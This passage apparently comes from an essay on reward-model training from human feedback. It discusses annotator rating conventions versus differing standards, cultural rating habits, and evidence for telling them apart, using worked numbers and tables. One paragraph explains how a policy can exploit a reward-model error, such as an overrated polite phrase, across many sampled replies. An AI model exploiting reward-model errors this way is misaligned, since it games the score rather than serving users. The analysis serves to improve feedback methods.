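One feedback model assumes that users leave a third of good replies and a third of bad ones unrated, which matches the record exactly. Another wrongly assumes that they leave two-thirds of bad replies unrated. If the learner starts with even odds on each reply, the accurate model gives every unrated reply a 50% chance of being good. The inaccurate one gives a one-third chance, which is better here because two of the three unrated replies are bad. The probability of getting all three right is 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the inaccurate one. (The paper multiplies by one factor of two-thirds too many, but its conclusion holds.)

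The inaccurate model does better because it compensates for a second mistake, the learner's assumption that good and bad replies are equally common when two-thirds are bad. A developer therefore has to check a feedback model against replies of known quality as well as users' clicks.

### No chance to ask

A seller who is unsure what a buyer's pause means can ask, and a buyer who sees the price fall can realise that the seller has misunderstood. Training a reward model on stored data provides no way to check what annotators meant, and annotators don't see what the model learns from their feedback. This limit applies to the usual procedure rather than to all AI systems, since a developer can interview annotators and a chatbot can ask whether an answer helped.

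The seller in the Tokyo story gives away $10,000 once, but a policy can exploit an error in the reward model in every conversation. Suppose the reward model overrates a polite phrase that appears in 5% of a model's replies. If the model writes 64 replies to a prompt, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%. A system that picks the highest-scoring reply will choose one with the phrase almost every time if the error outweighs the other differences between replies.

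### One nation, many habits

Annotators may not fit the single national style of silence that negotiation stories usually describe. *CARE* (2025) describes a dataset of cultural preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Five of the Japanese annotators were workers who had lived abroad, and the other annotators were international students. They earned $18 an hour and knew they were helping to make language models more culturally aware.

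These annotators may be well qualified to judge answers about their cultures, but their rating habits may not be typical of people who have never left their home country. Their high agreement could also partly reflect similar lives. Estimating habits from each annotator's own feedback, as I-SABL does, is therefore safer than assuming them from nationality.

### A different convention or a different standard

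The most serious objection to correcting scores for convention is that they may have been read correctly in the first place. If an annotator gives low scores because he expects more from an answer, raising them would remove his opinion from the data.

Some disagreements are about standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health experts evaluating AI systems disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging can't settle such disputes. A correction that treated one group of clinicians as harsh markers would favour the other group's approach without anyone having decided it was better for patients.

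*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation so that models can learn the systematic part. But conventions and standards are both systematic, so a model could learn either one without it being clear which.

Suppose two annotator pools score medical answers with and without a source. Pool A's scores average 4.2 with a source and 3.8 without. The next table gives two possible sets of scores from pool B, each averaging 3.2.

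| | Pool A | Pool B, stricter scale | Pool B, sources matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a source | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Without a source | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| After matching pool B's average and spread to pool A's | – | 4.2 and 3.8 | 4.2 and 3.8 |

The correction recovers the right scores if pool B only uses a stricter scale. But if its members care more about sources, the same correction removes most of that concern from their scores, and the reward model would learn that leaving out a source hardly matters to anyone. The corrected data are identical in both cases.

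In the raw scores, pool B's gap is much wider in the last column. To help explain this, a developer could check whether pool B also separates good and bad answers more sharply on other qualities, such as tone or arithmetic. If the gap is wider only with sources, a difference in standards is more likely. Like the earlier test of measurement invariance, this check would miss a standard that lowered every score equally.

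| Evidence | Suggests a different convention | Suggests a different standard |
|---|---|---|
| Blind choices between the same answers | Both pools make the same choices | Pool B more often rejects answers without a source |
| Scores after everyone learns what each number means | The gap between pools shrinks | The gap remains |
| Paid time to edit answers until they are good enough | Both pools make similar changes | Pool B adds sources |
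| Interviews about low scores | People explain how they use the numbers | People explain what the answer lacks |

No single row settles the matter, because people with uniformly higher standards can make the same choices as everyone else, and annotators may accept a new definition of the numbers just to be cooperative. Editing is perhaps the most useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a scale. If Paul gives an answer a 3 and then leaves it unchanged, he probably considers it adequate. If he spends ten minutes finding a source, the developer should keep his low score. Thomas's observation about language learners suggests also looking in the interviews for objections to having scores translated. Annotators with a different standard have good reason to object, while those who only use the scale differently should be willing to accept the translation.

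When the evidence is mixed, the developer can train one policy with the correction and one without it, then ask new people from pool B to choose between the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which answer. If they prefer the uncorrected policy's answers, the correction probably removed something they cared about.
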